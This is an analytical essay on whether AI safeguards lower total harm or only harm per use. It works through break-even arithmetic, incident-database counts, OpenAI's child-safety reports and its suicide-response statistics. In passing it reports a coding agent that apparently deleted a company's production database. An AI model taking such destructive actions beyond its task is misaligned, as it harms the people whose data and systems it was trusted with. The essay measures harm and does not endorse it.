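# Do AI safety measures lower total risk, or only risk per use and per unit of capability?

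## Rates, totals and the arithmetic that connects them

AI safety measures, or safeguards, are the technical and organisational steps that developers take to keep AI systems from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, monitor how people use their products, and restrict access to the strongest systems. They often report the results as rates, such as the share of conversations that go wrong or the number of crashes per million miles. Total harm can rise even while these rates fall, because it also depends on the amount of use, and use of AI has grown very quickly.

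Suppose a company's chatbot holds 10 million conversations about health in a year, and one in 10,000 leads a user to follow advice that injures them. That makes 1,000 injuries. The company then adds a safeguard that halves the rate to one in 20,000, but the chatbot becomes popular and conversations grow fivefold to 50 million. Injuries rise to 2,500, even though each conversation is half as dangerous as before. To judge whether the safeguard helped, we would also need to know how many conversations would have taken place without it.

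### The identity and the break-even reduction

Absolute risk is the total expected harm over a stated period and for a stated scope, in this case 2,500 injuries in a year from one product. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm: conversations, miles, agent tasks, attempted attacks. (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it in nearly those words.) Risk intensity is expected harm per unit of exposure, and it has two parts, the frequency of failure and the severity of a failure when one occurs. Putting these together gives an identity:

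**absolute risk = exposure × frequency of failure × severity**

The last two terms make up the usual definition of risk in safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety-critical industries judge potential accidents by severity times likelihood. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, also treats AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. It concludes from this that a model considered in isolation has no fixed amount of risk, because the amount changes with the conditions of deployment.

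Road-safety researchers have used the full three-term version for decades. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes the expected number of injured people as the product of exposure, accidents per unit of exposure, and injured people per accident. The units cancel, so the equation is true by construction. It doesn't show whether the three terms move independently, and Nilsson notes that analysts seldom investigate how safety measures change the amount of traffic. He also complains that people tend to overlook exposure once they have calculated a rate from it.

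Actual counts vary by chance around the expected total. Nilsson treats accidents as rare random events that follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If a product causes four deaths a year on average, the standard deviation is two, and a year with six deaths is weak evidence that anything has changed. At 2,500 injuries a year the standard deviation is 50, so a 10% rise would be much stronger evidence of a change.

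How much must a safeguard achieve to keep the total level? Let exposure grow by a factor of *g* while the safeguard cuts risk intensity by a fraction *r*. The new absolute risk is the old one multiplied by *g*(1 − *r*). Setting that product equal to 1 and solving for *r* gives the break-even reduction:

***r* = 1 − 1/*g***

To keep total risk from rising, risk intensity must fall by 50% if use doubles, 67% if it triples, 90% if it grows tenfold and 99% if it grows a hundredfold. The imaginary chatbot needed an 80% cut and got 50%. Going from a 90% cut to a 99% cut means removing nine in ten of the remaining failures. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to roughly 850 million in December 2025. If each user's exposure had stayed the same, the break-even reduction would be about 84%. If use triples and the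 average failure also does twice the damage, failures per use must fall by 83%.

American coal mining in the 1970s is a well-documented example. According to the US mine-safety table *Injury experience and worktime data at all coal mines*, hours worked rose by 38% between 1973 and 1976, so the break-even reduction in deaths per hour was about 28%. The actual reduction was 23%, which made each shift substantially safer, but total deaths still rose from 132 to 141.

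### How the denominator can reverse a trend

A rate divides harm by a unit of exposure, which is the denominator. In the coal table, the size of the improvement depends on the denominator. Between 1973 and 1976, deaths fell by 27% per employee, 23% per hour and only 8% per ton of coal. For AI products, the choice of denominator can even determine whether the rate rises or falls.

A product might have the same million users two years in a row, but each user makes four times as many queries in the second year because they have come to rely on it more.

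| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Queries | 100 million | 400 million |
| Harmful failures | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures per million queries | 10 | 5 |
| Failures per thousand users | 1 | 2 |

Risk per query has halved, but risk per user has doubled. Risk per task may have risen even more. If users now assign longer jobs, so that a task takes 80 queries instead of 10, the number of tasks falls from 10 million to 5 million, and failures per 10,000 tasks rise from one to four.

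All of these rates are correct, but they suit different people. An engineer comparing two versions of the model needs failures per query, while a parent deciding whether a child should have an account for the year needs failures per user. The total is the same with either denominator. 400 million queries at five failures per million and a million users at two failures per thousand both come to 2,000 failures. It is therefore a good habit to multiply any quoted rate by the number of queries or users it applies to, which gives the total.

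*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that a denominator is easy to find for driverless cars, because companies and regulators can count miles. Choosing one is much harder for hospitals, where the paper lists three candidates: every output a model generates, every clinical decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Each gives a different rate for the same harms. A hospital that installed software producing twice as many background alerts per patient could halve its harm per output without making any patient safer.

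A safety limit set as a rate does not cap total risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, so the permitted total rises in proportion to hours flown. They also cite a British nuclear limit that applies per plant-year. Running a plant harder does not raise its limit, but building more plants still adds to the national total. Capping total risk therefore requires either capping exposure as well or tightening the rate as exposure grows.

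### Risk per unit of capability

Another ratio divides risk by what a system can do. By this measure, a model counts as an improvement if it can do far more than its predecessor and is only slightly more dangerous. The idea is intuitive, but nobody has a unit of capability to divide by.

Ratios need a scale with equal steps and a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, reviews the usual measures of AI capability and finds none that meets both conditions. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability or a trivial one. Elo-style ratings convert into odds of winning, which is fine for chess but doubtful for most other work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and its intervals come from a modelling assumption. Its values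 also depend on convention, so GPT-5's score changed from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, rescaled it. Epoch AI describes absolute values as meaningless on their own.

The same change in absolute risk can raise or lower risk per unit of capability, depending on how capability is measured. Suppose two models score 130 and 150 on Epoch's index, and the second carries 1.5 times the absolute risk of the first. Risk per index point is then 30% higher for the second model. Capability can also be measured by time horizon, which is the evaluator METR's estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon. At that rate, a 20-point gain is four doublings, or a factor of 16, so risk per hour of time horizon is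 more than 90% lower for the second model.

Some proposals combine several measures into one unit. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) multiplies a model's training compute by a score for autonomy and a score for reach, much as bank regulation weights assets by risk. All three measures are proxies, and the autonomy and reach scores run from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector. If every developer doubled its reach at once, the reach scores would not change, which is a serious drawback for measuring totals.

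Models can still be ranked by capability. Lewis allows that a higher score is usually evidence of a better model, so the claim that a model is "more capable than the last one, and lower in absolute risk" can be true or false even without a unit of capability.

Greater capability can raise three terms of the identity, namely severity, exposure and the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds. On severity, *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms adopting AI, finds that greater capability increases the damage from a security breach only when the system also receives more authority. Exposure rises because people give a better system a wider range of tasks. On the chance of success, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk that improve the odds at individual steps of an attack, speed attacks up and let less skilled people try.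 Improvements at each step compound. An attack with five steps succeeds about 3% of the time if each step has a 50% chance of working, and about 33% of the time if each has an 80% chance.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, notes that greater capability may also strengthen safeguards, and that limits on access or execution can reduce risk without reducing a model's abilities. Capability is therefore not a measure of danger, but Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier developers mostly define acceptable risk by capability thresholds. These thresholds use capability as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm, and often leave out the circumstances of use.

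### Whose total, and compared with what

A claim about absolute risk still needs a scope, such as one model, one developer or the whole world. When a developer retires an old model and moves its users to a safer one, the new model's absolute risk rises from zero, but the developer's total falls. If the safer model instead draws users away from a rival's less safe product, the developer's total rises and the world's falls. A developer that bans a fraudster who then switches to another company's model reduces only its own risk.

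Several companies reason from the world's total risk when that favors them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found at least six whose safety frameworks consider marginal risk (the difference a model makes relative to some baseline) with competitors' models as the baseline. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released a similar model with weaker protections, relaxing one's own would add little risk. Williams and colleagues answer that accidents, such as harmful health advice, increase with the number of people exposed, so a second product with weak protections would harm additional people.

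The baseline for measuring added risk also moves as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available, and warns about a drift toward the second kind. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the existing risk, each increase looks minor compared with the previous release, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Percentages also hide the size of an increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls for stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

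So far the totals have been gross, counting only the harm an AI system causes. Net risk subtracts the harm the system prevents or displaces, and Mengesha and colleagues hold that a full analysis must consider it. Suppose an AI adviser injures five people per million uses and the human or website it replaces injures eight. Ten million uses cause 50 injuries. If every use replaced the older source, the uses also avoided 80 injuries, and net risk is minus 30. If only half did, and the rest were questions people would otherwise never have asked, the uses avoided 40 and net risk is plus 10. Once more than 62.5% of uses replace the older source, net risk is negative and growth with the same mix of uses lowers total harm, so no break-even reduction is needed.

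Net figures depend on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much risk the models add. This works for fraud or hacking, which have a history, but there is no earlier baseline to subtract for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

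### Substitution, accompaniment and risk compensation

The discussion above describes totals but not their causes. A safeguard can relate to risky activity in three ways. In substitution, the safeguard or a safer system replaces a riskier practice, which shrinks or stops. For example, a developer might withdraw an agent that could send emails unsupervised and offer one that asks first. In accompaniment, safety work grows alongside a risky practice that would have grown anyway. In risk compensation, people take more risk because a safety measure has reduced the harm they expect from doing so.

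The test is to ask what the developer would have done without the safeguard. For the email agent, the answer has to be that it would have gone on offering the unsupervised version. For the health chatbot, which ended with 50 million conversations and 2,500 injuries, the verdict depends entirely on the growth that the company would have allowed had the safeguard never existed:

| Conversations without the safeguard | Injuries without it | Injuries with it | Effect of the safeguard |
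|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 fewer |
| 25 million | 2,500 | 2,500 | none |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 more |

All three rows have the same before-and-after record. The top row is a case of accompaniment, so the safeguard deserves full credit even though injuries rose from the year before. In the other two, the company expanded because it had the safeguard, and the expansion cancelled or outweighed the safeguard's benefit.

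Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* describes the same range, with partial, full and more than full offset, and some economists have built formal models to predict which will occur. Trammell distinguishes risk compensation from crowding out, where safety work by outsiders leads a developer to do less of its own. His AI example of risk compensation is training on human feedback, which makes models more reliable and so may make some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. He does not claim to know how large the effect is.

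Trammell's clearest case is aeroplanes. If they had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would have flown, and there would have been fewer crashes in total. Early safety work therefore raised the number of accidents by making mass flying possible. Later safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, and Trammell thinks little of that gain was lost to riskier flying, because airlines have little to gain from recklessness once their planes are full and fast. Few people would call the early work a mistake, because the flights were worth having. A rise in total risk can be acceptable when the benefits of use outweigh it.

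## What incident databases show once use is counted

Public databases of AI incidents are the natural place to start when asking whether total harm from AI is rising. One of them, the AI Incident Database, is a crowdsourced collection, drawn mainly from the news, of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Its editors review submitted reports and merge those about the same event into one entry. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,200 entries in October 2025, built from 5,300 reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find news articles about AI causing or threatening harm and group those that describe the same event. According to Santoro, it holds thousands of entries.

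The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These totals will change because the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years. The editors also probably miss many incidents in regions with less media coverage, according to Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series and describes both limitations.

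There is no comparable total for 2026 yet. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 109 entries that the editors added from February to April. That pace, equal to 436 a year, doesn't show how many incidents have occurred in 2026, because some of the entries describe earlier events. Atherton, who edits the database, spent part of those months searching Balkan and south-eastern European news for events it had missed. Nine of the first 25 entries on the list describe events from 2024 or 2025, and one of the 109 concerns a purported deepfake of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023.

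### Dividing by use

Growth in AI use is best documented for ChatGPT, which had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 300 million a year later. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million for late February 2026. In November, Adam Fry, who heads OpenAI's consumer products, put the figure at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

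For a rough division, take the midpoint between each year's opening and closing number of users, with 850 million for the end of 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 233 | 362 |
| ChatGPT weekly users (midpoint) | 220 million | 575 million |
| Incidents per million weekly users | 1.06 | 0.63 |

Incidents rose by 55% and users by 161%, so incidents per user fell by 41%. The size of the fall depends on arbitrary choices, such as when to count users. It is 27% using the number of users at the start of each year and 45% using the number at the end.

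Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may be a better guide to recent growth than chat. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting all the AI chips sold to date. Compared with that growth, a 55% rise in incidents would be a 66% fall per unit of capacity. But the periods do not match, and capacity is not the same as use, since chips can stand idle and one agent task can take far more computing than a chat. If use of agents did grow as fast as capacity, harm per unit of agent work would have to fall by 78% to keep total harm from rising. The database can't be used to check whether it fell that far, because only seven of the 109 entries in Atherton's list fall under agents and workflow tools going wrong in operation. One of the seven is a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's production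 database.

### Why the falling quotient proves little

Many of the incidents in the numerator are unrelated to the use counted in the denominator. The largest group in Atherton's list, with 22 entries, is scams that use synthetic media, such as fake videos of doctors selling miracle creams. The victims need not have used ChatGPT, and the scammers may well have used something else. Other entries concern facial recognition, robotaxis, and a navigation system that reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, so nobody could match them to the right product's users.

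A matching denominator would still leave a problem. A raw count, as Abraham and colleagues point out, also depends on how likely people are to notice and report an incident:

**recorded incidents = exposure × frequency of failure × share of failures recorded**

Dividing the number of reported incidents by exposure gives risk per user multiplied by the share of harmful events that the database catches. Suppose the database caught 1% of harmful events in 2024. If it caught 0.6% in 2025, the 41% fall could have occurred with almost no change in risk per user. If it caught 0.4%, risk per user would have risen by about half. If growing press interest pushed the share up to 2%, risk per user would have fallen by about 70%.

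The share of incidents that get recorded could have risen or fallen. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, which would mean that the share rose. But the international press, which covered the first lawyer to file citations invented by a chatbot, will not cover the thousandth. The number of journalists and database editors also hasn't grown 2.6-fold in a year. In addition, some incidents are added late, which makes the most recent year's count too low. The average reporting delay was 170 days among the driverless-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied.

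News coverage and the database also reinforce each other. Early in 2026 the database's blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, *The Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale, crediting a "study". Such coverage encourages reporters to look for more cases, which the database's editors can then add.

The equation above also has no term for severity. The database counts an Amazon van stranded on tidal flats in Essex as one entry, the same as a Californian teenager who reportedly died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT for guidance on drugs. The number of entries also doesn't reflect how many people an episode harmed. When an update to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, let users sexualise pictures of real women and children, it produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour by one estimate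 that Booth cites, so even a hundred entries, one per image, would cover less than a minute of its output.

Researchers at MIT have tried to fill the gap by having language models rate the severity of each incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a check in which two experts independently gave each of ten incidents ten severity ratings. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models agreed at least that well with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion, but that is a low standard, and a trend in average severity based on such ratings would be unreliable.

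Comparisons between categories are somewhat more informative, because a change in the editors' workload should affect all of them. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious users have risen eightfold since 2022, while those involving misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. This is decent evidence that what people use AI for has shifted, or at least what journalists write about, but much weaker evidence about how much harm there is.

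### A check against mandatory reports

Driverless cars are a rare case where media-based incident counts can be compared with better data. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year, with penalties for non-compliance. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, month by month, with the collisions that companies had reported to the state since 2019.

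The two series were weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that either series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. News can lag behind events, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and no shift produced a statistically significant correlation.

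They then compared phases, an idea they take from public health. During an epidemic, officials often can't trust the case numbers, but they can still act on a judgement about whether an outbreak is emerging, accelerating or under control. Abraham and colleagues define six such phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and assign each month to one of them by rule. The database and the state's records produced the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.062. (The paper puts the overlap between the two series at 85 months, though the dates it gives span only 74.)

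Sparse data explain much of this. The database has 75 incidents in 128 months, or about 0.6 a month. If incidents occurred at random at that constant rate, about 56% of months would have none, and the actual share was 57%. A month without an entry is therefore almost no evidence about what happened on the road. The two sources also record different events, since companies must report minor scrapes and reporters prefer crashes that are dramatic or injure someone. The database is no guide to the total number of collisions, though it may still be a fair guide to the worst crashes, which this comparison did not test.

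For the four years from December 2020, Abraham and colleagues could also calculate incidents per mile. The raw count stayed flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the period. They take this to suggest that the number of incidents reflects growth in driving rather than increasing danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a slope at least this steep more than a quarter of the time, and the data fit a constant rate per mile about as well as a falling one. Waymo's own crash rates are better evidence because they are based on far more miles.

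Since the automatic method failed, Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts read the reports and judge the phase. They demonstrate this by picking out Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. All three mark changes in how many driverless cars were on the road, as they acknowledge, and not in how safely the cars drove. To draw conclusions about safety from these changes, they assume that profit-seeking companies avoid making their cars more dangerous. That is plausible for cars, but it can't be used to test whether risk per mile has fallen, because it already assumes that the risk hasn't risen.

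### Deepfakes and the missing exposure

Deepfake use isn't recorded the way annual mileage is for cars. Santoro asks what one would count: the synthetic files people generate, the people who see them, or the situations in which a fake could do damage. There is no register of any of these.

Abraham and colleagues fall back on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star a project to bookmark it. They add up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months, to get a rough index of how many people have the tools. Their model then compares 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 with that index and with Google searches for "deepfake", a measure of public attention. In the model, incidents relative to the tools available jumped in March 2022 and stayed above the earlier baseline for all 43 remaining months. The raw count did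 not rise sharply until 2023.

The result holds across different half-lives for a star and changes to several other settings, but those checks don't test whether stars track use. Many people star a project and never run it. A fraudster can pay for a commercial service without starring any project, and one user may make a single video or ten thousand. Deepfake tools have also become much easier to use. If the average owner of such a tool now makes more fakes than in 2020, the model would count that growth in exposure as a rise in risk.

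The method also probably cannot detect whether safeguards work. The full six-phase rules classify the period since March 2022 as "endemic mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues label it "endemic unmitigated" because, they argue, nobody has shown that an outside intervention lastingly reduces deepfake risk. That judgement is reasonable, but it does not come from the data. They do find a large drop after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and none after broader measures such as the EU's AI Act. They attribute the difference to a platform's ability to block fakes at a single point, whereas no law can reach thousands of anonymous users running copied software. This may well be right, but recorded deepfake incidents were close to zero until 2023, so the TikTok result must rest on very few cases.

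### OpenAI's child-safety reports

Company records avoid some of these problems, because an incident doesn't have to interest a journalist to be counted. American companies that learn of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI submitted 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and says it submitted 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026.

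Growth in use explains only a small part of the first increase, which was 79-fold. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in an August 2025 post that weekly users had grown about fourfold in a year (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the rate of reports per user had stayed constant, 947 reports would have become about 3,800. Reports per user therefore rose about 20-fold.

New features must account for some of the rest. ChatGPT's free users gained image uploads in May 2024, and a much better image generator arrived in March 2025. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload abuse material and ask the model to describe it in detail, or who work it into sexual role-play, neither of which is possible with a text-only chatbot. The number of users doesn't measure this kind of exposure, so the number of uploaded images would be a better denominator.

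Detection also affects the number of reports. OpenAI compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, a technique called hash matching, and uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to find material that nobody has catalogued. Human experts review what the classifiers flag. A company that extends such checks to more of its traffic will file more reports even if its users' behaviour doesn't change.

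The published figures are not enough to separate these causes. A 20-fold rise could come from five times as many attempts per user and a fourfold increase in the share that OpenAI catches, or from a rise in detection from 4% to 80% with no increase in attempts. To show which, OpenAI would need to publish the number of image uploads, report uploads and text requests separately, and estimate how much its older systems missed. That estimate is unusually hard to make because possessing abuse material is a crime in the United States, so, as OpenAI points out, companies may not use it to test their own models, even in simulated form.

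A report also doesn't necessarily mean that the model caused any harm. OpenAI reports requests and uploads whether or not its systems blocked them, and it may file several reports about one user or one image. If a better classifier stops an upload that an older one would have let through, the number of reports rises even though there is less harm.

The second increase looks quite different:

| First half of | Reports to NCMEC | Growth in reports | Growth in weekly users | Growth in reports per user |
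|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 79-fold | about 4-fold | about 20-fold |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 1.7-fold | about 1.8-fold | 0.94-fold |

The last row uses 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 900 million in late February 2026. Reports rose by 69%, roughly in step with use, and reports per user fell by about 6%. The 6% fall is not good evidence of a gain in safety, because features and detection kept changing and the reports cover all of OpenAI's products, not just ChatGPT. Still, the number of reports that NCMEC and the police have to deal with grew quickly while the rate per user hardly changed.

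A single company's procedures can greatly distort a national count. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 linked to generative AI. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of them, and none of those contained information that the police could act on. They came from Amazon's scans of data for training AI models, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Scanning training data is itself a safeguard, and it produced most of the apparent surge in AI-related abuse. About 182,000 reports, or 12% of the total, involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

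### What reporting laws will supply

Santoro considers the missing denominator, a measure of how much AI is used, the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He argues that if reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, reporting may have improved, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled, and without a denominator nobody can tell which. He is right that deployment has to be measured first, but OpenAI's figures show that a denominator removes only one of the four explanations. Even with a fair idea of how many people use ChatGPT, we are left with a 20-fold rise that could come mostly from more misuse or mostly from better detection.

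The denominator also has to count the events in which harm can occur. Santoro gives the example of hiring, where an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. That figure counts companies rather than the individual decisions in which applicants can face discrimination. Employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening, and vendors don't report how many decisions it affects.

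Two laws will improve the count of incidents, which is the numerator in any rate of incidents per use. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of certain general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Regulators should therefore learn of some failures that journalists would not have found, such as those inside a company.

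Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical cases meet the reporting thresholds, so mandatory reporting will miss most of the harms in the incident databases. Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT severity ratings, told Booth that invasions of privacy and the erosion of rights look minor individually but add up to significant harm. Leaving them out is a serious omission when measuring absolute risk, because millions of small harms can outweigh a few large ones. Requiring developers to report incidents also does little to capture scams in which nobody knows what tool the criminals used.

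Serious AI incidents will hopefully be rare, but small yearly counts vary too much by chance to show a trend quickly. New reporting requirements can also raise the counts even if incidents don't become more common. After a 2024 US law required online platforms to report child sex trafficking, their reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children attributes the increase to the law. A jump in reported AI incidents after a reporting law takes effect should be interpreted the same way.

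Abraham and colleagues want the EU to extend its reporting duty to incidents of every kind, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. This would give regulators a much fuller count of incidents, but still no measure of use to divide it by. California requires driverless car companies to report both their collisions and their annual mileage. The equivalent for chatbots and agents would be a yearly count of conversations, image uploads and completed tasks, filed alongside the incidents. Developers should be able to produce much of this from their logs, since they already meter much of the use for billing.

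## ChatGPT and conversations about suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of being suicidal and how much better its latest model responds to them, two weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. Outsiders can combine the estimates with the growth in use to ask whether the total number of bad responses rose or fell.

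According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI calls this an initial estimate that may change materially. Because these conversations are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms could greatly inflate the estimate, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms for its detection system to be useful. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary users, false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15%.

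### Three ways of measuring the improvement

OpenAI's headline claim was that responses falling short of its desired behavior had become 65–80% less common. The range covers three areas. The fall was about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and 65% both for psychosis and mania and for suicide and self-harm. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI also gave results from two other measures:

| How OpenAI measured it | Older model | Result for the October 2025 model |
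|---|---|---|
| Production traffic (real conversations) | GPT-5, August version | 65% fewer undesired responses |
| Clinicians grading 630 responses to difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% fewer |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August version | Acceptable responses up from 77% to 91%, or 61% fewer failures |

The production figure is the most relevant to total harm because it covers real conversations. But OpenAI gave only the relative change. A 65% fall could mean the failure rate went from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first case would affect ten times as many people as the second. The figure also depends on the detection system, since OpenAI can't grade responses in conversations it never identified as being about suicide.

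The other two measures use conversations that OpenAI chose because models tend to handle them badly. These hard cases are good for comparing models, but the failure rates are much too high to apply to ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that they do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the test conversations as close to a worst case. They are typically very long, and OpenAI seeds them with bad responses from earlier models, so the new model has to break the pattern set by those responses.

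Clinicians have expertise that an automated grader lacks, but they often disagree about what makes a good response. Across the three areas, pairs of experts gave the same verdict 71–77% of the time.

Combining percentages from different rows leads to odd results. If the October model failed 65% less often than the August model and 52% less often than GPT-4o, then the August model, the original GPT-5, failed about 37% more often than GPT-4o. That is possible, but more likely the two percentages come from different conversations and different graders.

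Even a single type of test can give unstable results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) compares the August and October models on difficult conversations in which users express an intent to harm themselves. The share of acceptable responses rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, which cuts failures by nearly half. The GPT-5.1 document, published 16 days later, gives both models the same score, 89.3%, in a category with the same name. For requests for self-harm instructions, the reduction in failures was larger in the second document (60%) than in the first (44%). A change in the test conversations or in the automated grader could explain both differences.

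### From a rate to a yearly total

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues use the suicide figures to demonstrate a general method. It begins with a "monitoring question", which specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. Here the subject is conversations between Americans and AI chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Fixing these in advance stops an analyst from counting deaths in one year and bad responses in the next.

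Mengesha and colleagues then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, and divide one by the other to get harm per unit of exposure. The directions of the two trends determine the category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A question is unclassifiable if the data don't support an answer in either direction. AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms, for example, were judged unclassifiable because nobody records failed attacks.

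To estimate how many Americans use chatbots each week, they take the 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who are American. To include users of other chatbots, they divide that number by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gives about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, though people who use two chatbots are counted twice. They assume that 0.15% of these users have exactly one relevant conversation each week, which comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

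Mengesha and colleagues then estimate the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responds badly, using OpenAI's results on difficult conversations, some of which OpenAI published only as graphs or relative changes. They assume 60% through July 2025, while GPT-4o was the default model, 20% for August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October. They apply the same shares to every chatbot, not just ChatGPT. Multiplying each month's conversations by that month's share and adding the results gives 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

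| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Bad share | 60% | 33% | down 44% |

With three times as many conversations, the share of bad responses would have had to fall by 67%, from 60% to 20%, to keep the total at 2.4 million. It fell to 33%, so there were about 1.6 million more bad responses than the year before.

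Mengesha and colleagues classify this as "mitigating" because exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, even though total harm grew by two-thirds. The category depends only on the direction of each change, not on which was larger. They note that a mitigating trend can coexist with large and growing absolute harm, and that readers should always look at the underlying estimates too.

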